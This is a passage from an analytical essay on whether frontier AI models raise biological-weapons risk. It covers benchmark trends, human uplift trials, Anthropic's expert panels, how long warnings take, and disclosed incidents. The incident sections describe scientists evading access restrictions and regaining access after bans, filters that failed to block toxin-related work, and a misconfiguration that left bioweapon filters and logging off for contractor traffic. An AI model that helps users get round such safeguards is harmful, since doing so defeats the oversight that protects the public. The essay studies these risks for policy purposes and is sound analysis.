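SecureBio keeps several of its benchmarks private, which gives some protection against leaks. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about 61% both on the original VCT and on a revised version that makes it harder to guess answers without the relevant knowledge, which is fairly good evidence that such guessing does not explain its score. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exploratory OpenAI test, Bio-Probe, with stronger protection against leaks. The model must predict the outcomes of real experiments that the scientists have not yet shared publicly, so it can't have read the answers. But the test uses only 21 results from seven academics, and it is too new to show a trend.

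OpenAI's VCT score rose by about 8 points in the year from o3 to GPT-5.5, and then by about 9 points in the seven months from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, or about 15 points a year. Progress may have nearly doubled in speed, or one of the three models may have been unusually good or bad for its time, and three scores are too few to tell which.

The general index shows a break. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's version now has one trend line for models since Mythos and a lower one for earlier models. Anyone who had extended the earlier line would have expected weaker models than the ones that followed.

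### From a slope to a date

As an invented example, suppose that models score 60 on a biology benchmark, gain 10 points a year, and become dangerous at 80. Dividing the remaining 20 points by 10 points a year shows that they would become dangerous in two years.

A forecaster might easily be wrong about the slope by a quarter. If the score really rises by 12.5 points a year, it crosses the danger level after about 19 months, and if it rises by 7.5 points a year, after about 32. These dates are 13 months apart, even if the forecaster knows the starting score and the danger level exactly. An error in the starting score matters less. A change of four points, like the one in Opus 5's result when Anthropic updated its software, would shift the date by about five months.

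In reality, nobody knows the danger level. The next table allows it to vary as well.

| Score at which danger begins | Rise of 7.5 points a year | Rise of 10 points a year | Rise of 12.5 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 24 months | 18 months | 14 months |
| 80 | 32 months | 24 months | 19 months |
| 90 | 48 months | 36 months | 29 months |

The forecast now runs from just over a year to four years, and it still assumes that the score rises in a straight line.

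The real VCT figures give a similar spread. OpenAI's models would go from 61% to 80% in about 28 months at the slower of their two recent rates, and in about 15 months at the faster. Results from more models would narrow that range, but they would not show that 80% has any special importance.

This gap is harder to close than the statistical ones. CB-1 and CB-2 are descriptions of what people could do with a model's help, not scores, and trials with people are needed to test whether written answers carry over to laboratory work. Even if an index had perfect data and a steady slope, somebody would still have to decide what level counts as dangerous.

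A trend line does support a weaker forecast, that frontier models will keep getting better at answering written biology questions. Scores have risen for more than three years across many companies and tests. The forecast is only about the general direction, so a new model that does worse on one or two tests doesn't refute it.

A rough date is enough for some decisions. In the invented example, a developer could plan to have its safeguards ready within 14 months, because the cost of finishing them early would be modest. A government that wanted to halt training shortly before models became dangerous would need a much more exact date, which benchmarks and scaling laws cannot provide.

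## Whether AI lowers the expertise needed in practice: the human trials

Several teams have tested whether AI can make up for a lack of expertise. AI made little measurable difference to novices doing laboratory work but a large difference to novices doing tasks at a computer.

### The Active Site trial

Between June and August 2025, Active Site ran the largest laboratory trial, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so many were new to the laboratory but not to the subject.

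Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in an equipped laboratory. They attempted five tasks that together model a virology workflow, using harmless stand-ins. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour course on using AI, but no biology instruction or written protocols, and they could try most tasks as often as they liked. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

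The researchers registered their main measure before the trial began. It was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four.

That doesn't show that AI made no difference. The range of effects that fit the data comes from a standard formula:

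- Difference: 5.2% − 6.6% = −1.4 percentage points
- Standard error: √(0.052 × 0.948 / 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 / 76) ≈ 3.8 points
- 95% interval: −1.4 ± 1.96 × 3.8, or about −9 to +6 points

The formula is rough when so few people succeed, but a method better suited to small counts gives a similar range, from about −10 to +7 percentage points. The gain of roughly 15 points that forecasters had expected is well outside this range, but it includes a gain of 6 points, which would have nearly doubled the success rate, from 6.6% to nearly 13%.

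Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They calculate that at the 6.6% rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A trial would need more than 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

### Signs of a smaller benefit

Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped somewhat. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. On one of them, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, which narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80% and 63%, and the difference was significant. But comparing only the people who stayed is less reliable than comparing everyone, because different kinds of people may have stayed in each group. Testing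 several tasks also makes it more likely that at least one result will be significant by chance.

The researchers also divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group completed the step. These 21 results are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because only people who completed an early step could go on to the later ones. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the findings as a positive trend that was not statistically significant.

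Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability of some benefit. This interval is narrower than the one for the simple ratio of the two groups' completion rates, 0.24 to 2.62 (the matching upper ends are a coincidence). But the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it carries less weight than the result they had registered in advance.

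### What the trial left out

The trial could have understated AI's usefulness. Participants had at most 156 hours, because they weren't allowed to study the tasks outside their sessions, and a real attacker could take longer. Many in the AI group also made limited use of the models, and 40% never uploaded an image. However, on the one task with enough successes to check, people who used AI more or uploaded more images did no better.

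The trial could also have overstated what a novice could do alone. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and split it into separate tasks. Participants didn't have to combine the tasks into one project or hide what they were doing. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that participants could set up a working laboratory or complete a whole project without more expertise or resources.

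One finding complicates the argument that tacit knowledge keeps novices out. The planners expected one task to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group completed it. Both groups also rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Evidently, some skills that are hard to write down can be shown on video, which was available before chatbots.

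### The Los Alamos pilot

A much smaller trial had results more favorable to AI. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) studied ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. They attempted a common, harmless research procedure that took about three days. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five could use only the internet.

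On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI finished, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in AI's favour would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four of the five people with AI had finished. The paper gives the control group's total as three, although it reports only one success on the first attempt and one more on the second.

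Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the trial didn't measure what novices could do on their own. Romero-Severson and colleagues call it a pilot and say their results are consistent with uplift but cannot establish it. They think future studies should focus on recording how people use AI, because participants vary too much for conventional significance tests to be useful. Such records could show how a model helps, but policymakers also need to know the size of the effect, and measuring it requires larger groups.

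Romero-Severson and colleagues found that their task was too easy, since people without AI could mostly do it, which left little room for improvement. The Active Site trial had the opposite problem. So few people in either group finished that a few more or fewer successes would have changed the result.

### Novices at the computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by the company Scale AI and SecureBio, tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems that people can solve entirely on a computer. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Those with AI could consult several models and compare the models' answers.

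Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to a little over 17% with it, or roughly three and a half times. The headline figure of 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) is higher because it is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer rather than the share of right answers. The effect is large, and chance is not a plausible explanation for it.

AI helped on seven of the eight sets. On SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), novices averaged 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while expert virologists without AI had averaged 22.2%. Novices with AI also beat the experts' average on a test about human pathogens (41.3% to 31.0%) but fell short of it on one about molecular biology (25.3% to 32.5%). On the eighth set, a long virology problem for which participants had received the central research paper, people without AI did slightly better.

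The comparison with experts may overstate the novices' relative performance, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while Zhang and colleagues designed the study to give novices ample time. Some of the novices were also not typical members of the public, since they had experience testing language models or writing prompts for them.

Each result also rests on fewer people than the total of 57 suggests. Ten people without science backgrounds answered the written and multiple-choice questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes with only the internet. The other 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task each. The researchers could see when participants used AI on the study's own platform but couldn't rule out use elsewhere. If people in the control group cheated by using AI elsewhere, the true effect would be larger than the reported one.

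About 90% of the participants with AI showed no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the safeguards barely hindered misuse. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, because the participants were answering test questions, which a filter may treat differently from an open request for help with a weapon. The finding also predates the stricter biology filters that Anthropic introduced in 2026.

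### How both results can be true

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, compares the two novice studies and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. The quality of the AI can't easily explain the gap, because both studies used leading models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. Chance probably can't explain all of it either. The Active Site trial's odds ratio is about 0.8, with a rough 95% interval from 0.2 to 3.0, which barely overlaps the computer study's interval.

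The most important difference is that a novice at a computer can simply submit the model's answer, while a novice in a laboratory has to understand the advice, carry it out by hand and notice when something has gone wrong.

Even on computer-based tests, novices did not get the full benefit of the models. They scored 27.7% on the VCT with access to several models, while one of those models, o3, scored 43.8% on its own. On most tests with suitable data, the best model alone beat the novices using AI. A novice who cannot judge an answer may reject a good one or accept a bad one, and physical work gives them many more chances to make these mistakes.

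Completing several tasks is also much harder than completing one. Suppose a project has three tasks and a novice has a 40% chance of succeeding at each, independently of the others. The chance of completing all three is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, close to the actual rate in the Active Site trial. If AI raises the chance on each task to 50%, the chance of completing all three rises to 12.5%. AI would then nearly double the number of people who finish, but a trial the size of Active Site's would still probably find no significant difference.

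So the laboratory result rules out a large effect on novices from mid-2025 models, but not a smaller one that would matter if many people tried.

### How the result changed estimates of the risk

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies expert prediction, asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to forecast the Active Site result before they saw it (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

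| Forecasters | Median forecast without AI | Median forecast with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most forecasters overestimated how well the novices would do, with or without AI. Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, perhaps because people who have done a job for years forget how hard it was to learn. But the groups of forecasters were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

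The forecasters also estimated the chance of a major outbreak caused by people in 2028, meaning one that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The definition includes laboratory accidents as well as attacks. The median estimate was 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters put the chance at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more.

Three months later, 65 of them answered again after learning the result. The median fell to 0.2%, but only 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial's result most accurately, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. The forecasters cut their estimates of what novices could achieve in the laboratory much more than their estimates of the outbreak risk.

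The forecasters would also have reacted only moderately to a bad result. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a later trial in which 25% of people with AI finished, against 5% without it. That result would have raised their median estimate of outbreak risk from 0.3% to 0.7%. They seem to think that much of the risk comes from accidents, skilled people and other sources that a novice trial doesn't measure. So even if they are right about novices, that doesn't settle whether a precautionary stop is justified.

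These estimates are opinions about a rare event, and nobody can check whether 0.2% is more accurate than 0.3%. But they show how much a group of informed people thought the trial should count. In a post for METR (2026), Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, considers the result informative because it lowered some people's estimates of the risk and established how well novices do without AI, which experts had disputed. But he thinks policymakers should treat a trial as one source of evidence among several, since nobody knows whether such trials overstate or understate AI's effect outside the study.

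### Would newer models help novices more?

No laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published by early December 2026. The closest substitute is a new analysis by SecureBio and RAND of participants' conversations with the models in the earlier trial. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes this analysis and reports that the mid-2025 models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. The newer models also handle badly written questions better, so a new trial could find more uplift.

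This weakens any argument that the 2025 result reflects a permanent limit on what novices can do with advice. But the analysts compared the models' advice and didn't test new novices in a laboratory.

The forecasters expected slow change. After learning the 2025 result, they predicted that 7% of people with AI would finish if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They made these predictions before the new analysis appeared, and they had overestimated AI's effect the first time, so they may have overcorrected. If they are right, and the rate without AI stays near 6.6%, even a 2030 repeat of the same size would probably be too small to detect the effect.

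Righetti says the scarcest resource for a larger trial is people who can run it well, not money. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which he compares with an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. Most of the costs are fixed, so testing another model on participants already recruited adds little to the total.

### Trained biologists

The novice trials bear mainly on CB-1, Anthropic's threshold for helping people with basic training to produce known weapons. CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, depends on how much AI helps people who already have advanced training. Most of the public evidence on that comes from Anthropic's system cards, and all of it concerns written plans.

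In the first trial of the series, which Anthropic ran in May 2025, novices with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high on their weapons-acquisition plans as novices with only the internet. Epoch AI criticised the threshold that Anthropic used to interpret this result. Any such threshold is hard to justify because the ratio compares marks on a rubric, and a plan with two and a half times the marks may be no more likely to succeed if it still contains one mistake that would ruin it.

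For later models, Anthropic tested biologists with doctoral-level training but no background in weapons or biodefence. In one trial, reported in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, they had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult but published procedure in virology. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

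| Who wrote the protocols | Number | Average critical failures out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |
| Anthropic's mark for a notable result | – | Below 1.8 |

The group with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a control group of six people who had only the internet. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best attempt had two critical failures. Small differences between the model groups mean little, since people with Opus 4.6 did worse than people with the older Opus 4.5. Those with Opus 4.5 also had four days to use their 16 hours, while the others had three.

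A moderate drop in the average number of failures can greatly increase the share of protocols that have none. Suppose a protocol is equally likely to fail at each of the 18 points, and the failures are independent. Fewer than one protocol in 100 would then have no failures if the average were 4.3, compared with about 15 in 100 if it were 1.8, roughly a twentyfold increase. Someone with a sound protocol would still have to do the laboratory work, which Anthropic calls a significant gap.

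In a second trial, ten biologists with similar training used Mythos Preview to write plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. The graders judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed, and they found the results similar to those for earlier models. Specialists, by contrast, could consistently produce largely workable scenarios. Anthropic concluded that the model multiplies existing ability but does not replace expertise.

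By November, the company was testing teams of experts with Mythos 5.2. None of their reports scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but the model seems to have saved a lot of time. According to the passages of the system card that Mowshowitz quotes, graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5, a model from September. In each of two research scenarios, at least 13 of the 16 participants said they couldn't have done the task in 16 hours without the model.

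These estimates of time saved are opinions about what would have happened without AI, which people can misjudge. In the Active Site trial, people without AI became more convinced over the eight weeks that it would have helped them, while people who had it became less convinced that it did. A control group of equally expert teams without AI would measure the time saved much better. Even if the estimates are right, saving time on a plan with low feasibility doesn't make the plan workable, although a team that can test ideas faster may find a workable plan sooner.

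### How good the evidence on CB-2 is

Anthropic's decisions about CB-2 depend heavily on expert opinion. For Mythos Preview, the company asked more than a dozen specialists to rate the model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 meant rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The median rating was 2, which meant the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two biologists gave it a 3, and nobody gave it a 4.

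Anthropic had set two thresholds for this exercise. It would treat a median score of 2 as a meaningful sign of CB-1 ability, and a score of 4 from at least a third of the experts, with a minimum of three experts, as a meaningful sign that the model might have reached CB-2. Mythos Preview therefore met the first threshold and was far from the second. These thresholds partly answer Mowshowitz's later question about what score would have counted, at least for this model and exercise.

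The size of the panel limits how much such a result can show. If none of 13 experts gives a 4, the top rating, the share of all similar experts who would do so is probably below about 21%. With eight experts, the limit rises to about 31%. With three, it is 63%, so even if none of them gives a 4, most similar experts might still do so. These limits assume that the panel is a fair sample, but a company chooses its experts and decides how long they have with the model.

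For Mythos 5.1, in September, some panels may have had fewer than ten people, and only three experts gave feedback on chemical weapons. Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological abilities, although it had let outsiders examine a version of the model for other risks. It is still plausible on the published evidence that Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2, but that evidence depends on a few people's judgement, and outsiders cannot check most of it.

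Automated tests are easier to repeat, but they have their own problems. In one, a model analyses a small set of experimental data and designs biological sequences that work better. Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with 57 skilled people who had taken the test since 2018. On average, the model did better than three-quarters of them, though not as well as the best. When Anthropic used the test on Mythos 5.1, people were allowed two to three hours, while the model could use tools for up to two hours and about $50 worth of text. A larger allowance might have raised the model's score, in which case the test would understate what a determined user could get from it.

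The verdicts are also consistent across models. Anthropic reports in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Independent mistakes by small panels would be unlikely to produce the same verdict for every model. But Anthropic designed all the exercises, so a shared fault in the method could.

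### Do experts gain first?

Some critics think trials with novices test the wrong people, because a novice needs help with almost everything, while a trained biologist may need help with only one or two things. If they are right, AI will make skilled people dangerous first, and novice trials will provide a warning only after the greater danger has arrived.

In a made-up example, a project requires ten abilities, of which a trained biologist lacks one and a novice lacks eight. A model has a 70% chance of making up for each missing ability, independently of the others. The model therefore raises the biologist's chance of success from zero to 70%, but the novice's only to about 6%. A trial with 77 novices would have four or five successes on average, which might not be statistically significant, even though the model helps the biologist a great deal.

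The example also shows how quickly novices could catch up. If the model improves to a 90% probability of supplying each ability, the biologist's chance rises to 90% and the novice's to 43%. A result like Active Site's would then be weak evidence about the next generation of models.

Novices far outnumber experts, so the usual reply is that a small uplift for millions of people could add more danger than a large one for a few thousand biologists, many of whom work in institutions that would notice unusual behaviour. This is a good reason to keep testing novices, but it doesn't show that they would become dangerous first. A small group with one skilled member might also need much less help than either kind of trial assumes.

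A second reply is that experts have less to gain because they already know much of what they could learn from a model. Several specialists who tested Mythos Preview said it helped most where they knew least, though one cautioned that people may simply not notice a model's mistakes outside their own field. If AI helps experts mainly by filling gaps in neighbouring subjects, it could still matter a great deal for a project that needs several specialities.

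The trials of written work raise further doubt about the claim that experts gain first. Mythos Preview working alone averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the biologists who used it. Five runs are too few to make that difference meaningful, but there is no sign that the biologists' training added much to the finished protocols. Novices in the computer study also often did worse than the models alone. If a model can do the written part of a project without help, the user's knowledge matters less for that part, and an expert's remaining advantage is in judging the result and doing the physical work.

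There appears to be no published laboratory trial comparing trained biologists with and without AI, so the claim that experts gain first is still an inference, though a reasonable one. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting such trials now, but expects them to be substantially harder than the one he helped run. Expert teams are difficult to recruit, success is harder to define when the work is new, and research that could be misused needs closer oversight.

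## Whether a warning would come in time

Laboratory trials are the best test of whether AI makes people more dangerous, but by the time their results appear, developers have released newer models. Anyone who wants to wait for such evidence before stopping needs it to arrive early enough to use. As an inequality, the condition is:

time to measure + time to decide + time to act < time to serious misuse

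Both sides of the comparison start when people first get access to a model that can give dangerous help. Measuring ends when researchers have good evidence of the danger, deciding ends when a company or government has chosen a response, and acting ends when the response works.

The time to serious misuse is harder to estimate. An attacker may get everything they need from a model long before they attack, and new filters would then come too late even if the attack were still a year away. Restricting a model would therefore help only if it happened before the attacker stopped needing the model, although police and health agencies would have longer to act.

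### Time to measure

The Active Site trial took four people's full attention for more than a year, according to Luca Righetti's post for METR. The team had to design and pilot the laboratory tasks, get ethical approval and recruit the participants. The results came out about six months after the eight weeks of laboratory work. Four new frontier models launched while the trial was running.

Companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release, so they can't run a trial like this on every model. Righetti proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps one every six months at first. Companies would still run benchmarks on each new model, and the trials would show how far to trust the benchmark results.

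Even then, the evidence would arrive late. Suppose a new trial starts every six months and its results come out eight months after it starts, as Active Site's did. If a model were released just after one trial began, the next would start almost six months later and its results would come out eight months after that, about 14 months after the model's release. The average delay would be 11 months. If the organisers reported their findings within a month of the last laboratory session, the longest delay would fall to about nine months and the average to six.

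Righetti also suggests a continuous trial, which would keep recruiting people and give them new models as they came out. That would remove most of the wait for a trial to start. But he thinks users may be slow to learn how to get the most from a model, and that other developers may need months to build tools that make it more useful. An early result might still understate the danger, because a model could become more dangerous after it was tested even if its developer never changed it.

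### Time to decide and act

In the United States, there is no limit on how long officials can take to decide how to respond to a warning. Bettelheim and Owens describe the current system as voluntary consultations between AI companies and federal officials, and report growing calls for the government to review models and set safety standards instead. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, points out that no US policy requires anyone to evaluate frontier models for biological risks to national security (quoted in Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). Officials who received an alarming trial result would have no duty to respond to it. Agreeing in advance on which results would trigger a response could reduce this part of the delay to days.

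How quickly a developer can act on a warning depends mostly on whether it already has the means to do so. In June 2026, users lost access to Claude Fable 5 three days after its launch. But good filters can take months to build, and security work can take even longer. Anthropic moved the target date for the first phase of its most ambitious security research from May to September 2026 to concentrate on another goal.

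Righetti therefore separates the date when a developer must start building safeguards from the date when they must work reliably. The developer has to start well before a trial shows that the safeguards are necessary. Starting early also gives the developer time to test the safeguards under real conditions and reduce the number of legitimate scientific questions they block.

The next table shows how much time preparation could save. The waits of 14 and nine months are the longest calculated above, but the three months for deciding and six for acting are invented.

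| Preparation | Measure | Decide | Act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 months | 3 months | 6 months | 23 months |
| Trigger agreed in advance | 14 months | Almost none | 6 months | 20 months |
| Trigger agreed and safeguards ready | 14 months | Almost none | Almost none | 14 months |
| The same, with faster reporting | 9 months | Almost none | Almost none | 9 months |

Measuring takes most of the time in every row. A developer can avoid that wait by turning on its safeguards at release, before it has proof that they are needed, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025. The trial would then help it decide whether to tighten or relax them.

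### Releases that nobody can undo

Righetti's proposal applies only where a developer can largely reverse a model's release. If a trial shows that a closed model's safeguards are too weak, the developer can strengthen them on its own servers. Righetti thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely, but not if the possible harm is too great or the next trial is too far away.

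Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, a warning comes too late, however quickly researchers find the danger, because people can keep using their copies even if the developer publishes a safer version. The developer therefore has to measure the danger and decide what to do before publishing, and delaying publication has value because it keeps open the option of withholding the model.

Dangerous biological data poses the same problem, because once it is on the open web, nobody can recall it, and a developer can use it to train a model years later. More than 100 researchers have endorsed a framework that would restrict a narrow band of high-risk data and leave most biological data open, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026).

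Tests of the best closed models can give some advance warning of what open-weight models will be able to do. Whether that warning comes in time depends partly on how far open-weight models trail closed ones in biology. The size of that gap is uncertain, and a gap measured on benchmarks may not match the gap in practical help. Suppose a trial of a new closed model starts on the day of its release and produces results eight months later. If an equally capable open-weight model is released six months after the closed one, the results come two months too late to influence that release. If the gap is a year, governments and developers have four months to respond.

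Even a closed release is only partly reversible, because other companies can copy some of a model's abilities, and withdrawing the model would not affect the copies. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes recent unauthorised distillation campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories. Anthropic's research suggests that a distilled model can help with dangerous biology even if the copied conversations contain little about it, and the original model's safeguards don't carry over.

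Anthropic competes with these laboratories, and outsiders can't check most of its evidence. But it reports no such attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which it offered to the general public. On this evidence, withholding a model is better protection against copying than releasing it and planning to withdraw it later.

### What the lack of attacks proves

Nobody knows of a biological attack that AI made possible. If such attacks happen at random, at an average rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−rT), which falls to 5% when rT is about 3. By the usual statistical standard, T years without an attack therefore rule out only rates above about 3/T, a result known as the rule of three. For example, three years without an attack are compatible with a rate of up to about one a year.

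One attack a year is the highest rate that three years without an attack can't rule out on their own, but it isn't a sensible estimate, since biological attacks of any kind have been so rare. Three years without an attack also do little to distinguish between the more plausible rates. They would occur 74% of the time if AI led to one attack every ten years on average, and 97% of the time if it led to one every hundred years.

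Much of those three years is weak evidence, because earlier models were less capable. By Gates's account, AI became dangerous about ten months ago, and ten months without an attack can't rule out a rate of 3.6 attacks a year. If an attacker needs more than ten months for the physical work, we can't infer anything from the absence of attacks so far.

Experience is almost no guide to the largest catastrophes. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic estimated the chance that a well-resourced group would cause a catastrophe with a novel weapon. As Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the company gave each such group a 1–10% chance of trying and each attempt a 1–10% chance of success. If an attempt succeeded, the company put the chance that someone would use the weapon, or release it by accident, at 5–20% a decade. Multiplying these figures for ten such groups gives the range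 Mowshowitz reports, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 a decade.

The higher total is about 0.2% a year, and ruling it out would take 1,500 years without an event. Mowshowitz thinks several of the inputs are too low, especially the chance of an accidental release. Nobody can settle the disagreement by waiting to see what happens.

Mowshowitz also thinks that probably nobody will use AI to cause mass death until well after models have made it possible, because very few people want to and those who do face many other obstacles. If he is right, defenders would have more time than a purely technical assessment suggests. But for a time, models would already be dangerous while the absence of attacks still looked reassuring.

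### The five cases Anthropic disclosed

Some early signals have already appeared. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which people used its models for work that could help develop biological weapons. It believed no private company had published such evidence before.

The users were working scientists who had bypassed Anthropic's restrictions on where people can use its models. Three of the cases involved viruses, and two involved toxins or venoms. Several projects had state support, and one was to take place at a military research institute. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, and said it was not claiming that any of the scientists intended harm.

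The cases involved models from Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus classes, but not the more capable Fable or Mythos models. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but Anthropic's filters limited the work to two of its weakest models, and the company judged that these models had given mainly clerical help. In another case, Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design.

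Anthropic took the cases as evidence that states of concern were supporting significant research with both peaceful and harmful uses, and that people doing this research routinely evaded the company's controls. It did not conclude that Claude was making a biological threat imminent. In a separate review of 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, the company found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

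Outside experts disagreed about what the cases meant. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defence, called them "chilling examples" of state-sponsored weapons developers using AI. Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, saw them as real-world evidence that bad actors were covertly using advanced AI to improve their chances of making dangerous pathogens. Both had reviewed the findings before publication.

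Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that it was impossible to determine what connection, if any, the research had to a weapons programme. The pathogens were existing public health threats, which scientists have good reason to study, and the US military also funds research on infectious diseases. The users' secrecy could be a sign of a weapons programme, but they might have wanted the best tools for their careers. To judge, he would want to know what the researchers had published before, how they were funded and whether their country had an active weapons programme.

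Koblentz has the better argument about intent. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical programmes, which makes Weber's reading plausible. But nothing published ties these five projects to such a programme, and Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon.

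The cases also don't show how much AI changed what these scientists could do, but they do show that skilled people were willing to evade restrictions to use the models. This matters because most public tests of uplift have studied novices. Anthropic had designed its filters mainly to keep novices away from known weapons, and in the two cases about toxins and venoms, the filters mostly didn't block the work. The company concluded that it can't reliably determine an expert's purpose with filters and should offer its strongest biology abilities only to vetted users.

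The first case shows how long a signal can take to have a lasting effect. A filter blocked a request in May 2026, and Anthropic investigated and banned the accounts the same month, but the operator regained access within days. Anthropic told the authorities and other affected AI companies after investigating. The public didn't learn of the case until September.

### Eleven months without filters

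Anthropic pays contractors, mostly through outside vendors, to rate and test its models. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons were also off for this traffic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that roughly 50,000 people had this unfiltered access and produced about 133 million exchanges. Many of the vendors could not have screened out even the kind of person CB-1 describes.

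A setting intended for internal use had mistakenly turned off the filters. It had also turned off the logging that would have drawn attention to dangerous requests, which removed the warning that the filters were off.

Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything people had typed during those months, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the remaining 440 came from safety testing. Staff read the 62, along with 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company thinks the gap very probably did not raise the real-world risk.

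The review found nothing concerning in 30 random transcripts, which is reassuring. By the rule of three, though, nearly one in ten of the flagged safety tests could still have been concerning. No one can know how many dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 failed to flag, either.

In February 2026, while the gap was still open, Anthropic published a risk report that rated the risk from its models as very low. It has since raised the rating for that period to low. It also said the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about.

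In a second incident, a few contractors used models they weren't supposed to have, including Mythos Preview. They had access for several weeks, and for about two of them they could use Mythos Preview without the biological filters. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April and contained it within 90 minutes. In both incidents, noticing the problem took the company far longer than a quick technical fix would have. An estimate of warning time that counts only trials and decisions leaves out this delay.

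### Would near misses come first?

Some supporters of an early stop expect no usable warning before the first catastrophe. People who would rather wait can reply that making biological weapons is difficult, so failed attempts and partial successes should come first. The chance of a usable warning depends on how often attempts succeed and how often other people notice the failures.

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, and the authorities recognise each failed attempt with probability q. If attempts are independent and happen one after another, the chance that the first success comes before any recognised failure is:

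s / (1 − (1 − s) × (1 − q))

The next table gives the results for some invented values.

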